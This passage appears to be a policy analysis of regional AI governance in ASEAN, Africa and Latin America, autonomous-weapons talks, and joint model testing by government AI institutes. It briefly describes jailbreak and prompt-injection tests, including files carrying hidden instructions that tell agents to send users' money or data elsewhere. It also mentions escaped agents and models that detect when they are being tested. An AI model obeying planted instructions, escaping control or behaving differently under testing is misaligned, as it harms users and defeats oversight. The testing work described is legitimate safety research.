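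| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | OpenAI named no specific law |

All five first releases came before the Act's duties for models began in August 2025. Most were of an app or a feature, and the underlying model was often available in Europe through other products. OpenAI released GPT-5 in the EU and the United States on the same day, 7 August 2025, five days after the duties began. This launch is evidence against the idea that the new duties alone would keep frontier models out of the EU, but it is weak evidence, because it is a single case and the Commission could not yet fine anyone.

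Meta's licence shows that a company can withhold open weights only imperfectly. It denies companies based in the EU the right to build on the models, but Europeans may still use products that others have built with them. Meta cannot stop a developer in Warsaw from downloading a copy, though a firm with lawyers would probably obey the licence, so the restriction mainly affects businesses that are careful to comply.

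Anthropic had limited Mythos to selected organisations, and by May 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute was the only European public body that had tested it. Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access, according to Agence Europe, but AFP reports that American export control orders then delayed the EU's own tests for months. An EU official admitted that this could happen again.

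## Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America, 2023 to 2026

The European Commission could question OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped agents because EU law gave it that power. No other regional body has a similar power. ASEAN, the African Union and groups of Latin American ministers have adopted AI texts since 2023, but most are voluntary, and they deal mainly with what governments and users of AI should do. Many African, Latin American and Caribbean governments have, however, asked for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

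### ASEAN's guide and its supplement

In 2023 EU officials toured Asian capitals to persuade governments to write laws like the AI Act. ASEAN chose a lighter approach. In October Reuters reported that it had sent a draft guide to Meta, IBM and Google for comment. The draft did not list any unacceptable uses, and it asked companies to take cultural differences into account.

ASEAN's digital ministers adopted the final guide in February 2024. It draws heavily on a framework that Singapore had written for its own companies. The guide sets out seven principles, including fairness, safety and accountability, and advises companies on assigning responsibility for AI, managing data and models, and keeping customers informed. It also helps them decide how closely people should supervise a system, based on how likely and how severe the harm would be. A hospital might have a doctor make every final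 diagnosis, while an online shop could let its system recommend shoes unsupervised.

ASEAN's secretary-general called the guide a baseline standard for the region in *SG Dr Kao Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit* (Kao, 2025). ASEAN had written it mostly with older kinds of AI in mind, so in January 2025 the ministers approved a supplement on generative AI, along with a roadmap for responsible AI up to 2030. The supplement discusses risks such as false answers, deepfakes and leaks of confidential data. Among other measures, it recommends independent testing and incident reporting, which are matters for the companies that build models. But ASEAN set no threshold, required test or deadline, and OpenAI would face no penalty for ignoring the advice.

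Each ASEAN member can pass its own AI laws. Vietnam passed an AI law in December 2025, while Singapore has relied mostly on voluntary frameworks and testing tools.

### The AI Safety Network

Malaysia chaired ASEAN in 2025 and proposed a permanent forum for AI safety. It listed the forum among its priority economic deliverables for the year, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025). In Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025, ASEAN leaders adopted a declaration on establishing the ASEAN AI Safety Network, or AI SAFE.

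Members of the ASEAN AI Safety Network are to share knowledge, coordinate research and help one another develop safeguards. Participation is voluntary, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* (2025), and ASEAN's leaders left ministers to decide how the network would operate and who would pay for it. Universities, companies and civil society groups can take part. None of the functions CADE lists gives the network a right to see a model before its release, although its name resembles those of the government institutes that examine frontier models in Britain and elsewhere.

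The network has been slow to start. At the digital ministers' meeting in Hanoi in January 2026, Malaysia's minister, Gobind Singh Deo, said that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur (Free Malaysia Today). In July the secretary-general still spoke of formally establishing the network by the end of the year (Kao, 2026, *SG Remarks for WAIC High Level Dialogue on Global AI Governance*), so almost nine months after the leaders' declaration it had no record of testing models.

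AI SAFE could do useful work without legal power over developers. Its members could write shared tests in Khmer, Vietnamese and Tagalog and run them on models already on sale. Developers could not stop them, although they could decline to fix the problems the tests found.

### AI in the Digital Economy Framework Agreement

ASEAN's members accept binding rules when they see a commercial benefit. On 14 November 2026 they signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) in Manila after three years of talks. According to The Straits Times' *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*, it is ASEAN's first stand-alone binding agreement on the digital economy and enters into force 180 days after signing, which would be mid-May 2027. It covers subjects including data transfers, electronic payments, cybersecurity and AI.

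Officials have described looser arrangements on AI than the common rules The Straits Times describes. Allan Gepty, a Philippine trade undersecretary, spoke in September of "cooperation on AI and emerging technologies". He said that AI agreements within ASEAN usually involve technical cooperation such as training workers, and that members would negotiate specific programmes once DEFA was in force, according to SunStar's *Asean regional AI policy eyed amid digital economy pact signing* (2026). Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO (2025), had similarly described the provisions on emerging technologies in the negotiations as frameworks for cooperation.

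DEFA therefore seems to bind governments to work together on AI without requiring them to regulate developers. Its rules on data transfers may affect developers more, by making it easier to serve several countries from one data centre. Members that are ready for a project can also start it and let others join later, according to Gan Kim Yong, Singapore's deputy prime minister.

ASEAN's leaders adopted another AI text the next day, this time for small businesses. They encouraged members to strengthen voluntary frameworks and teach entrepreneurs to check AI output, according to Asianet Newsable's *ASEAN Leaders Back New AI Declaration to Boost MSME Digital Growth*. Small businesses may use AI more carefully as a result, but the text places no new obligations on AI developers.

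The region's banks may have found a better way to influence developers. At a meeting on 13 and 14 November, their associations agreed to prepare a roadmap for a common baseline on AI governance, according to the Daily Tribune's *ASEAN banks map regional AI governance framework* (2026). They want to overcome differences between national rules that make it harder for banks to use AI across borders. The associations could also agree on what evidence a bank should demand before it buys a model, such as the results of outside security tests, though they have not announced any plan to do so. A developer would find such a request much harder to ignore from the main banks of ten countries than from one Indonesian bank.

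### The partnership with Japan

Japan and ASEAN launched an AI Safety and Security Partnership at their Manila summit on 17 November 2026. Daily Tribune's *Japan pledges stronger ASEAN ties on security, trade, AI* (2026) reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, presented it as a response to the risks of rapid AI development. The partners will share information and good practice, according to 72news.ru's *Япония и страны АСЕАН осудили политику экономического принуждения* (2026), citing the Japanese news agency Kyodo.

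They had made more specific plans in January, when their digital ministers adopted a first joint statement on AI. Yoshimasa Hayashi, the Japanese minister, said many countries had voiced concern about relying too heavily on foreign systems. Japan and Cambodia agreed to work on a language model for Khmer, according to The Nation's *Japan backs ASEAN’s needs-driven AI development initiative*. The ministers also supported "meaningful human oversight" of AI systems in a text that Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published.

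Japan has had an AI safety institute since February 2024, so it can teach Southeast Asian officials how to test models. But like Southeast Asia, it has no frontier developer, so it cannot offer them early access to the most advanced models.

### Why ASEAN's rules stay voluntary

Under its charter, signed in 2007, ASEAN normally decides by consensus, so one government can block a text that the other ten want. Its members range from Singapore, an advanced economy, to Vietnam, a one-party state, as VCCI's *How ASEAN is testing the concept of digital multilateralism* (2026) points out. To impose a binding testing duty, all eleven would have to agree on the tests, the regulator and the penalties. They can agree on advice much more easily, because governments need not follow recommendations they dislike.

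The "ASEAN minus X" formula lets some members go ahead while others wait. Under the ASEAN Charter, it applies to carrying out economic commitments, and members must first agree by consensus to use it. A few willing governments therefore cannot simply use it to write frontier AI rules in ASEAN's name.

ASEAN also depends on both home states, the United States and China. In a 2024 joint statement with the United States, ASEAN leaders promised to prioritise work on AI governance and training (ASEAN, 2024). In Shanghai in July 2026, Kao praised China's AI governance initiative and proposed closer coordination on standards and safety. Singapore belongs to Pax Silica, while Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam have joined China's WAICO. The region uses technology from both countries. Some versions of Singapore's SEA-LION models, which are adapted to Southeast Asian languages, are built on Google's Gemma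 and others on Alibaba's Qwen.

A binding rule on frontier developers would fall almost entirely on American and Chinese companies, and either government could retaliate. Malaysia signed a trade deal with the United States on the day ASEAN's leaders adopted the AI SAFE declaration. In the deal, Malaysia promised to consult the US government before making any digital trade agreement that could endanger essential American interests.

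*Pragmatic pluralism*, a University of Cambridge report by Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025), calls ASEAN's approach "multi-alignment". It argues that by engaging with American, Chinese and Indian projects at once, ASEAN prevents any one power from dominating. Multi-alignment probably does protect members' freedom to choose suppliers, but it also leads ASEAN to avoid demands that would test a supplier's willingness to comply. On 16 November 2026 Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, called for an independent ASEAN policy on AI, which suggests that he did not think the region had one yet.

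### The African Union and the Kigali declaration

The African Union (AU) has 55 members, and its leaders can decide by a two-thirds majority if they fail to reach consensus. It can draft treaties, but these bind only the countries that ratify them. The AU adopted its convention on cybersecurity and personal data in Malabo in June 2014, but not enough countries had ratified it until June 2023. One article protects people from important decisions made solely by automated processing. This rule can apply to a bank that uses AI to reject loan applications, but it does not require the model's developer to test anything.

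In July 2024 the African Union's Executive Council, made up mainly of foreign ministers, endorsed a Continental AI Strategy. Its five aims for governments are to gain the benefits of AI, build skills and infrastructure, reduce risks, attract investment and cooperate. In the first phase, from 2025 to 2026, countries were to write national strategies, set up institutions to govern AI and find funding.

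Development comes first in most of the AU's work on AI. Turobov and colleagues sorted the themes of 99 AU documents from 2015 to 2024 and counted 66 mentions of digital transformation, compared with 19 of AI risks. The AU also worries about cultural fit. A note for the strategy's consultations describes AI that is "aligned with the culture and aspirations of the African people", but foreign developers do not have to show that their models meet that description.

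African governments met again in Kigali, Rwanda, in April 2025, and about fifty of them endorsed the Africa Declaration on AI. They proposed raising a $60 billion fund from public, private and charitable sources to invest in computing power, companies and skills. They also planned a scientific panel of African experts to study AI's risks and opportunities. If the panel gets funding, it could show foreign developers how their models fail in Hausa or Amharic. The governments set no conditions on how foreign developers test or release models.

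### Latin America's ministerial declarations

Latin America has many regional organisations, but its ministers have mostly discussed AI at a series of separate summits. Chile organised the first in Santiago in October 2023, with help from UNESCO and CAF, a regional development bank. Twenty governments signed a declaration on ethical AI and agreed to work towards an intergovernmental council. They wanted the technology to reflect the region's cultures and respect human rights, much as they had agreed in UNESCO's 2021 recommendation.

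Ministers adopted further declarations in Cartagena, Colombia, in August 2024, in Montevideo that October and in Santo Domingo in June 2025. In Montevideo they also adopted a roadmap of subjects for joint work. None of the declarations is binding, and the group has no regulator. If a Peruvian official found that a model gave dangerous medical advice in Quechua, no regional authority could order the developer to fix it.

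Some governments have put more effort into building their own models. Chile's national AI centre led a project with institutions across Latin America to train Latam-GPT on local material, and launched it in February 2026. The team started from Meta's Llama, so this attempt at independence still relied on weights that an American company had chosen to publish.

### Bills in Brazil, Chile, Nigeria and Kenya

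Brazil's bill would reach frontier developers most directly. The Senate passed it on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, which postponed its vote until 2026. Under the Senate's version, a developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must document its tests before selling the model in Brazil, record the risks it could not remove, and publish a summary of its training data. These duties resemble the EU's, and companies would owe them to Brazilian authorities whether or not the EU shared its files.

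Brazil's fines would be much smaller than the EU's, however. The bill caps the fine for each violation at 2 percent of a company's revenue in Brazil or 50 million reais (about $9 million), whichever is lower. A developer with annual revenue of $100 million in Brazil would risk at most $2 million per violation, while the EU could fine a company with OpenAI's 2025 revenue up to about $390 million. Brazilian authorities could also suspend a system, which would worry a developer more than a fine.

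Chile's government introduced a bill in May 2024 that sorts AI systems by risk, as the EU does, and the lower house approved it in 2025. Companies would classify their own systems and would not need approval before selling them. The main duties apply to how AI is used, so they would apply to a frontier developer mostly through products that it or its customers offer in Chile.

A Nigerian bill on the digital economy would let regulators demand information from AI providers and suspend unsafe systems. Press reports in January 2026 put the maximum fine at 10 million naira, about $7,000, or 2 percent of the provider's revenue in Nigeria. A Kenyan Senate bill from 2026 would create an AI commissioner and place stricter duties on high-risk systems. Neither country has many specialists who could check a frontier developer's technical claims, so regulators in both would depend heavily on what the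 company chose to tell them.

### What single governments obtained under older laws

Several of these countries have already used powers that predate any AI law to change what AI companies do on their territory. In July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts and threatened daily fines. Meta stopped and suspended its generative AI tools in the country. The authority lifted the ban at the end of August, after Meta agreed to tell users about the training and give them a simpler way to refuse.

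In the same month, Nigeria's competition regulator fined Meta $220 million over its handling of WhatsApp users' data. A tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025. The case was not about an AI model, but it shows that an African regulator can impose a penalty far larger than the $7,000 in the AI bill.

The clearest Southeast Asian case began on 10 January 2026, when Indonesia blocked xAI's chatbot, Grok, because people were using it to make sexual images of women and children without their consent. Malaysia blocked it the next day and the Philippines later that week. xAI restricted Grok's image tools and gave the three governments assurances. All three had restored access by early February. Britain, the EU and California were also pressing xAI at the time, so the restrictions on Grok's image tools cannot be attributed to the Southeast Asian governments alone.

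ASEAN's digital ministers met in Hanoi that same week, but the three governments had each imposed their own block under national law. They could act quickly because the harm was visible and an internet provider can cut off a website within hours. A block would be much less effective against a model with published weights.

### From Belén to the General Assembly

Regional groups have asked for much firmer rules on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack. At a meeting Costa Rica hosted in Belén in February 2023, more than thirty Latin American and Caribbean states called for urgent negotiations on a binding treaty that would ban some of these weapons and regulate the rest. The Caribbean Community, CARICOM, adopted its own declaration in September. In April 2024 members of ECOWAS, the West African regional body, met in Freetown, Sierra Leone,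 and also called for a binding treaty.

These governments found it easier to ask for binding rules on weapons than on commercial models. Few of them make advanced autonomous weapons, so they would give up little under a ban, while armed groups or foreign armies might use such weapons on their territory. They could also implement such a treaty themselves, whereas rules on frontier models would apply to foreign companies whose products their own businesses want.

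ASEAN was again more cautious. In February 2025 its defence ministers supported human control over the use of force, in line with international law, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Association of Southeast Asian Nations adopted joint statement on cooperation* (2025). They planned training, joint research and knowledge sharing, but no treaty.

Talks on these weapons have long taken place in Geneva, under a 1980 convention on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. The convention's members decide by consensus, so Russia could block a binding mandate on its own. It argues that existing humanitarian law is enough. Supporters of a treaty, led by Austria, also took the subject to the UN General Assembly in New York, where a majority suffices:

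| Assembly vote | For | Against | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | Against | For |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | Against | For |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | Against | Against |

The resolutions were modest. The first asked the UN secretary-general to collect governments' views, and the second set up two days of consultations in New York. Not every government that voted for them supported a treaty. The Biden administration supported the first two but preferred voluntary rules for military AI. The Trump administration voted against the third.

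Regional support was broad, but Mali voted against the first resolution and Burundi against the third. It is hard to say how many votes the regional declarations won, since most European and Asian states supported the resolutions too. But the declarations gave Latin American, Caribbean and West African diplomats a common position to take into the UN talks. In September 2025 Brazil spoke in Geneva for 42 states that considered the experts' draft text ready for negotiation.

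### The Geneva decision of November 2026

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, the governments in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules. Experts have two years to write a text. The Science Diplomat, a news outlet, reported that governments left open whether the rules would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

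Supporters of a treaty got a text and a deadline sooner than the United States wanted, but not the promise of binding rules that governments had sought in Belén and Freetown. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had asked for a completed treaty by 2026.

If the talks fail, the supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as governments did with land mines and cluster munitions. The 164 votes in 2025 far exceed the one-third of states that Finnemore and Sikkink expect a norm needs before it spreads quickly. But opponents of the resolutions include Russia, the United States and Israel, which develop or use increasingly autonomous weapons. A treaty without these states might make such weapons less acceptable, as happened with land mines, but it would not bind the armies most likely to deploy them.

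### Has regional governance worked better?

Turobov and colleagues argue that regional governance "outperforms" universal frameworks. They used a language model to sort 327 documents from ASEAN, the AU, the G20 and APEC (a group of Pacific Rim economies) by theme, then checked the quotations by hand. All four prioritized the same ten themes, including education, jobs and gender equality. From this they conclude that different institutions can reach similar results by different methods, which they call functional equivalence.

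On bias, for example, APEC recommends small pilots of rules, ASEAN recommends safeguards when a company deploys a system, the AU aims to narrow existing inequalities, and the G20 wants training data from many languages and cultures. The report concludes that "the safety outcome is the same". Comparing documents cannot establish this. Researchers would have to compare what happens to people, such as how often banks in each region wrongly reject women's loan applications.

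The paper also says that ASEAN "mandates" safeguards against bias, but the sentence it quotes describes what deployers "should" do, and ASEAN's guide is voluntary. It then treats ASEAN's audits of particular sectors and the EU's GDPR as equivalent ways to hold companies accountable for algorithms. But a bank customer in Lyon can complain under the GDPR to a regulator that can fine the bank, while a customer in Jakarta has to rely on Indonesian law because ASEAN's guide gives them no such right.

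Global bodies, like regional ones, have agreed on themes. All of UNESCO's members had already accepted a common list of AI principles in 2021.

The report is more persuasive on training and access. It notes that ASEAN has about 117 million informal workers, whom rules written for large companies may miss, and describes an ASEAN programme to teach 5 million young people, teachers and parents about AI. Regional bodies are well placed for this work because they know local languages and conditions and don't need a developer's permission. The report even counts such training as a form of enforcement. Training may well help a government that wants to follow a rule but lacks the skills, but it will not persuade a developer that has the skills and prefers to release its model sooner.

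Louisa Tomar of the Center for International Private Enterprise argues more narrowly, in an April 2026 article for Diplomatic Courier, that regional rules can create larger and more predictable markets, which would help small firms and attract investment. DEFA gives her case some support, although its benefits will depend on how members carry it out. But she judges regional rules by competitiveness, and an agreement can make a region more attractive to AI companies without giving it any say in how they test their models.

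By that second standard, neither global bodies nor regional ones other than the EU have achieved much. The Hiroshima code at least led several frontier developers to publish answers about their testing, which no ASEAN, African or Latin American text has done. On weapons, the regional groups had to go to the UN because the armies they wanted to restrain belonged to states outside their regions.

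## Joint model testing by government institutes, 2024 to 2026

Outside the regional bodies, some governments have developed their own expertise in testing frontier models and tried to share it across regions. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, they announced that their AI institutes would cooperate, and on 21 November ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco.

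### Ten members and a new name

The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes are Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only African member, Singapore is the only ASEAN member, and neither China nor any Latin American country belongs. Its *Mission statement* (2024) gives the group four tasks: research, joint testing, common ways of interpreting tests, and helping other countries take part. The members promise to share test results only "as appropriate", so each can withhold its findings.

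In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the group's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development, and adds that Britain would now coordinate the Network. It does not explain why the members dropped the word "safety", but Britain had removed it from its own institute's name that February, and the United States had done the same in June.

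The American institute's mission changed along with its name. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that national security had been used for too long as a pretext for "censorship and regulations", according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. The new Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was to help companies write voluntary standards, test models for threats to national security, look for hidden backdoors in foreign models and resist foreign regulation that Washington considered excessive. By October 2026 its name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

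The centre still studies dangerous capabilities, however. That month it and the company Scale AI presented DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. The models usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The bigger change was in whom the centre works for. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses it, said in February that the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network. The other nine members can learn a lot from American testers, but those testers are unlikely to be neutral about rules for American companies.

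### One model, three scores

The Network ran its first joint exercise in October and November 2024, just before the Network's launch. The American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. They chose easy public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) to learn whether they would get the same results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* shows that their results differed at first.

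| Institute | School maths problems, % correct | Reading comprehension, score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The three teams tested the model on the maths problems in nearly the same way, giving it eight worked examples and asking it to reason step by step. They compared code and transcripts and found that the gap in their scores came from how their software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much it let the model write. After they corrected for both, their scores were within two points of one another. If a regulator had set a pass mark of 92 percent, the model would have failed in Singapore and passed in Washington on the uncorrected scores.

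Debugging could not remove the gap of more than nine points on reading comprehension, because it came from differences in method rather than mistakes. The British and Singaporean teams gave the model basic instructions. The American team refined its instructions and had the model reason before it answered. The American score, which was higher, is closer to the model's best performance, while the British score may be closer to what a casual user gets. The higher score matters more for a dangerous skill such as hacking, since a determined attacker will also refine the instructions.

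The American institute also tested the model in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but the worked examples were all in English, which may have contributed to the gap.

### Safeguards in ten languages

The second exercise, published in June 2025, followed up on the language problem. All nine members other than the United States took part. They tested two models with published weights, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts on five subjects: privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Singapore ran all the tests, and the others judged the answers in languages their staff knew. Australia and Japan also repeated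 the Mandarin and Japanese tests on their own systems.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human judges found, on average, 85.1 percent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's. The paper does not reveal which model was which. Safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of the jailbreak attempts acceptably. Unexpectedly, the models did worse on privacy in English than in several other languages.

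The institutes also had a third model grade the answers, since human grading is slow and expensive. The automatic grader disagreed with the human judges on 18.9 percent of the Japanese answers, 15 percent of the Telugu ones and 10.6 percent of the Mandarin ones. The rate was at most 5 percent in English, Cantonese, Kiswahili and Malay. The disagreements often involved answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help. In one case, a user asked whether a lock of hair they had from a named man could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test needed and advised consulting a lawyer. The grader accepted this answer, but the human judge thought it encouraged the user to go ahead.

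Translating a test was not always enough to make it valid in another country. The Canadian team pointed out that copyright in T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had expired in Canada in 2016, so a prompt about infringing it no longer described anything illegal there. An institute in Kenya or Peru would need to rewrite such tests to fit its own law.

### Agents that commit fraud and solve hacking puzzles

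The same nine members ran a third exercise, published in July 2025, on agents, which are models that use tools and take a series of steps by themselves. The United States sent people to that month's Network meeting in Vancouver, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, but did not join the tests. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls the exercise the Network's largest to date.

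Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Testers gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as email and banking. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as obtaining a fake passport. In others, the user asked for something harmless, but a file or website contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to someone else. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks. France tried another model and a different grading prompt, while South Korea varied the models' settings and size.

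The larger model passed 46 percent of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23 percent. These figures partly reflect incompetence, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not use the tools, so they look more alarming next to the second exercise than they should. In English, agents failed about 30 percent of the harmless tasks in one of these ways.

The Canadian team found the opposite problem in Farsi. Agents often started harmful tasks but got stuck because they could not handle the translated tools. The team expects the agents to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves. The pass rate for hidden instructions was better in Farsi than in English, so a regulator who saw only that figure might conclude that Farsi speakers were well protected.

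Automatic grading was also less reliable with agents. One grader's ratings differed from human ratings on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other's on 23 to 41 percent. When an agent was told to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, both graders classified the request as harmless.

Britain led the part on hacking, working with Australia and the EU's AI Office. They gave two other models 40 professional-level puzzles from a benchmark called Cybench and 79 from an easier one, with ten attempts at each. They then varied the settings to see which affected the results. The choice of benchmark mattered most. Doubling the amount of text a model could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), barely helped. Both models ran into faults in the test computers, such as missing files, on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed, so their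 scores may be too low.

Seah and colleagues contradict themselves on one result. In their detailed analysis, the model they call E gets worse as its answers are made more random, while model F hardly changes. Their list of key findings swaps the two models. The error affects only one recommendation, on tuning the settings for each model, but another institute that relied on the summary would tune the wrong model.

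None of the three published reports describes a test of an unreleased model. The joint exercises are best understood as practice in testing, and the institutes say that the scores were not the main point.

### What the institutes agreed to recommend

The members turned this experience into common advice. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed eight points of agreement from San Diego, including that testers should state their aim in advance, report their uncertainty and consider different languages. In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul and completed its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which gives non-binding advice to outside evaluators who work for governments and businesses.

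The document covers tests that software can grade without a person checking every answer. Evaluators should first define the skill they want to measure and check that the benchmark measures it. A benchmark is of little use if the best models all score near the top, or if the questions were in their training data. Evaluators should then use separate questions to refine their instructions and to produce the final score.

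With a benchmark of 200 questions, for instance, testers might explore with five, refine their instructions on 150 and save the last 45 for the result. If they reported a score on questions they had already used to refine the instructions, it could overstate how well the model does on new ones. These proportions are a rule of thumb and matter less with a very large benchmark.

Several other recommendations address problems from the joint exercises. Evaluators should compare automatic grades with human ones on a sample, record every setting, note whether safeguards were switched on, and keep full transcripts. They should start with small trial runs to catch bugs. They should also look for cheating, such as a model finding the answers online, and for signs that a model detects it is being tested. A model may detect this without mentioning it in its output, and the document lists measuring this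 as an unsolved problem.

The document does not cover tests of agents, though it states that much of its advice applies to them too. It leaves three further subjects to other publications: how reliably an agent behaves from one run to the next, how to design the software that gives it tools, and how to set up the sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it from affecting real systems. The document was published without sandbox guidance in the same month that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names agents as a priority for the next round of guidance.

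Members also have not agreed on what to test first when money is short, how to test a whole product with its filters and tools instead of the model alone, or how much to publish. Canada's institute favours openness but would hold back details that could help someone build a weapon or get around a safeguard. Scale keeps DualChem's questions private so that developers cannot train on them. A ministry in Nairobi that wants to repeat such a test would therefore need the American government or Scale to share the questions.

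### How an institute gets to see a model

The simplest way to test a model is to use it as any customer would, through a public interface. An institute can use this method to learn how a chatbot answers medical questions in Swahili, but it often cannot tell whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it. The developer can also change the service between tests. If the model's weights are published, testers can run it on their own computers, repeat a test exactly and try removing the safeguards. With either method, testing usually begins after the model is released to the public.

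Testing before release normally requires an agreement with the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic signed such agreements with the American institute in August 2024. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the institute would get access to major models before and after release and suggest safety improvements, but that the agreements were not legally binding. Early access gives a developer time to fix problems that testers find. Depending on the terms, it may also let testers try a version without safeguards, which shows what an attacker could do if the safeguards failed.

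Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to legally require developers to provide access to their models, rather than relying on their goodwill. Inspectors can use this access to check a company's claims against the model itself.

The best-documented pre-release tests are British and American. Before Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, Britain's institute tested it and shared the results with its American counterpart, according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In 2026 the British institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

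Some of their findings led developers to change their safeguards. In September 2025, OpenAI said that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. The same month, Anthropic said that the two institutes had found ways around its safeguards, including a universal jailbreak (one that works for many kinds of harmful request). It redesigned part of its defences as a result. Neither company described postponing a launch. It is harder to establish whether a government test has ever delayed a release, because companies do not have to explain short delays.

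### Britain loses its early access and gets it back

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first letting the UK's AI Security Institute test it. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access.

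Later that month, news outlets reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain until American officials had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, citing Politico, attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official justified it by saying that "they're American companies". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

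The Trump administration dropped the request within weeks. The Telegraph first reported the reversal on 11 October, according to Rozen's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the next day that the institute would keep its early access. Narayan had lobbied for the change, and said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped bring ministers and technology executives together. Asked whether the reversal would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

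Critics usually say the institutes can test only what a developer chooses to show them. The British case suggests that even the developer's consent may not be enough, because its home government can also object. Kenya's institute would have much less to bargain with than Britain, which had the best-funded institute of its kind, a close alliance with Washington and a king who could host a summit.

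### Can shared methods make up for missing powers?

Even an institute with early access to a model usually cannot stop its release. If British testers found that a new model could help someone make a nerve agent, they could tell the developer and their own ministers, but they could not order the developer to delay the release. Access also does not guarantee useful results. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) examines how outside evaluators can make their findings useful now that leading companies have promised them access.

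Supporters of the Network can reply that governments need agreed methods before they can write good rules, and that a body with more power can use those methods later. The EU has already begun to do this. Its Code of Practice requires developers of the most advanced models to show that their evaluations are valid and reproducible, and much of the best-practice document explains how to meet those two standards. The AI Office belongs to the Network and enforces the AI Act, so what its staff learn in a joint exercise can help them judge a company's evidence.

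Governments without such a law could write the methods into contracts. A Kenyan ministry buying an AI service could require the supplier to pay for an outside test in Swahili that follows the document's recommendations, and to hand over the transcripts.

I find this reply convincing for products that governments buy, but less convincing for decisions about release. A law or contract also has to define which results are unacceptable, and the July document doesn't cover how to interpret results. Common interpretation was one of the Network's four original tasks. Ten governments may find it much harder to agree on a common interpretation than on grading software, because a limit that models must not exceed could stop an American company from selling its newest product.

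The Network's small membership also limits whose concerns its methods reflect. Rebecca Finlay heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and campaigners. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), she proposes linking the institutes with the UN's scientific panel so that more of the world could help decide what to measure. Latin American researchers could then propose tests in Quechua or Guaraní without waiting for their governments to found an institute. They would still need one of the ten members, or a developer, to run those tests on a model before its release.

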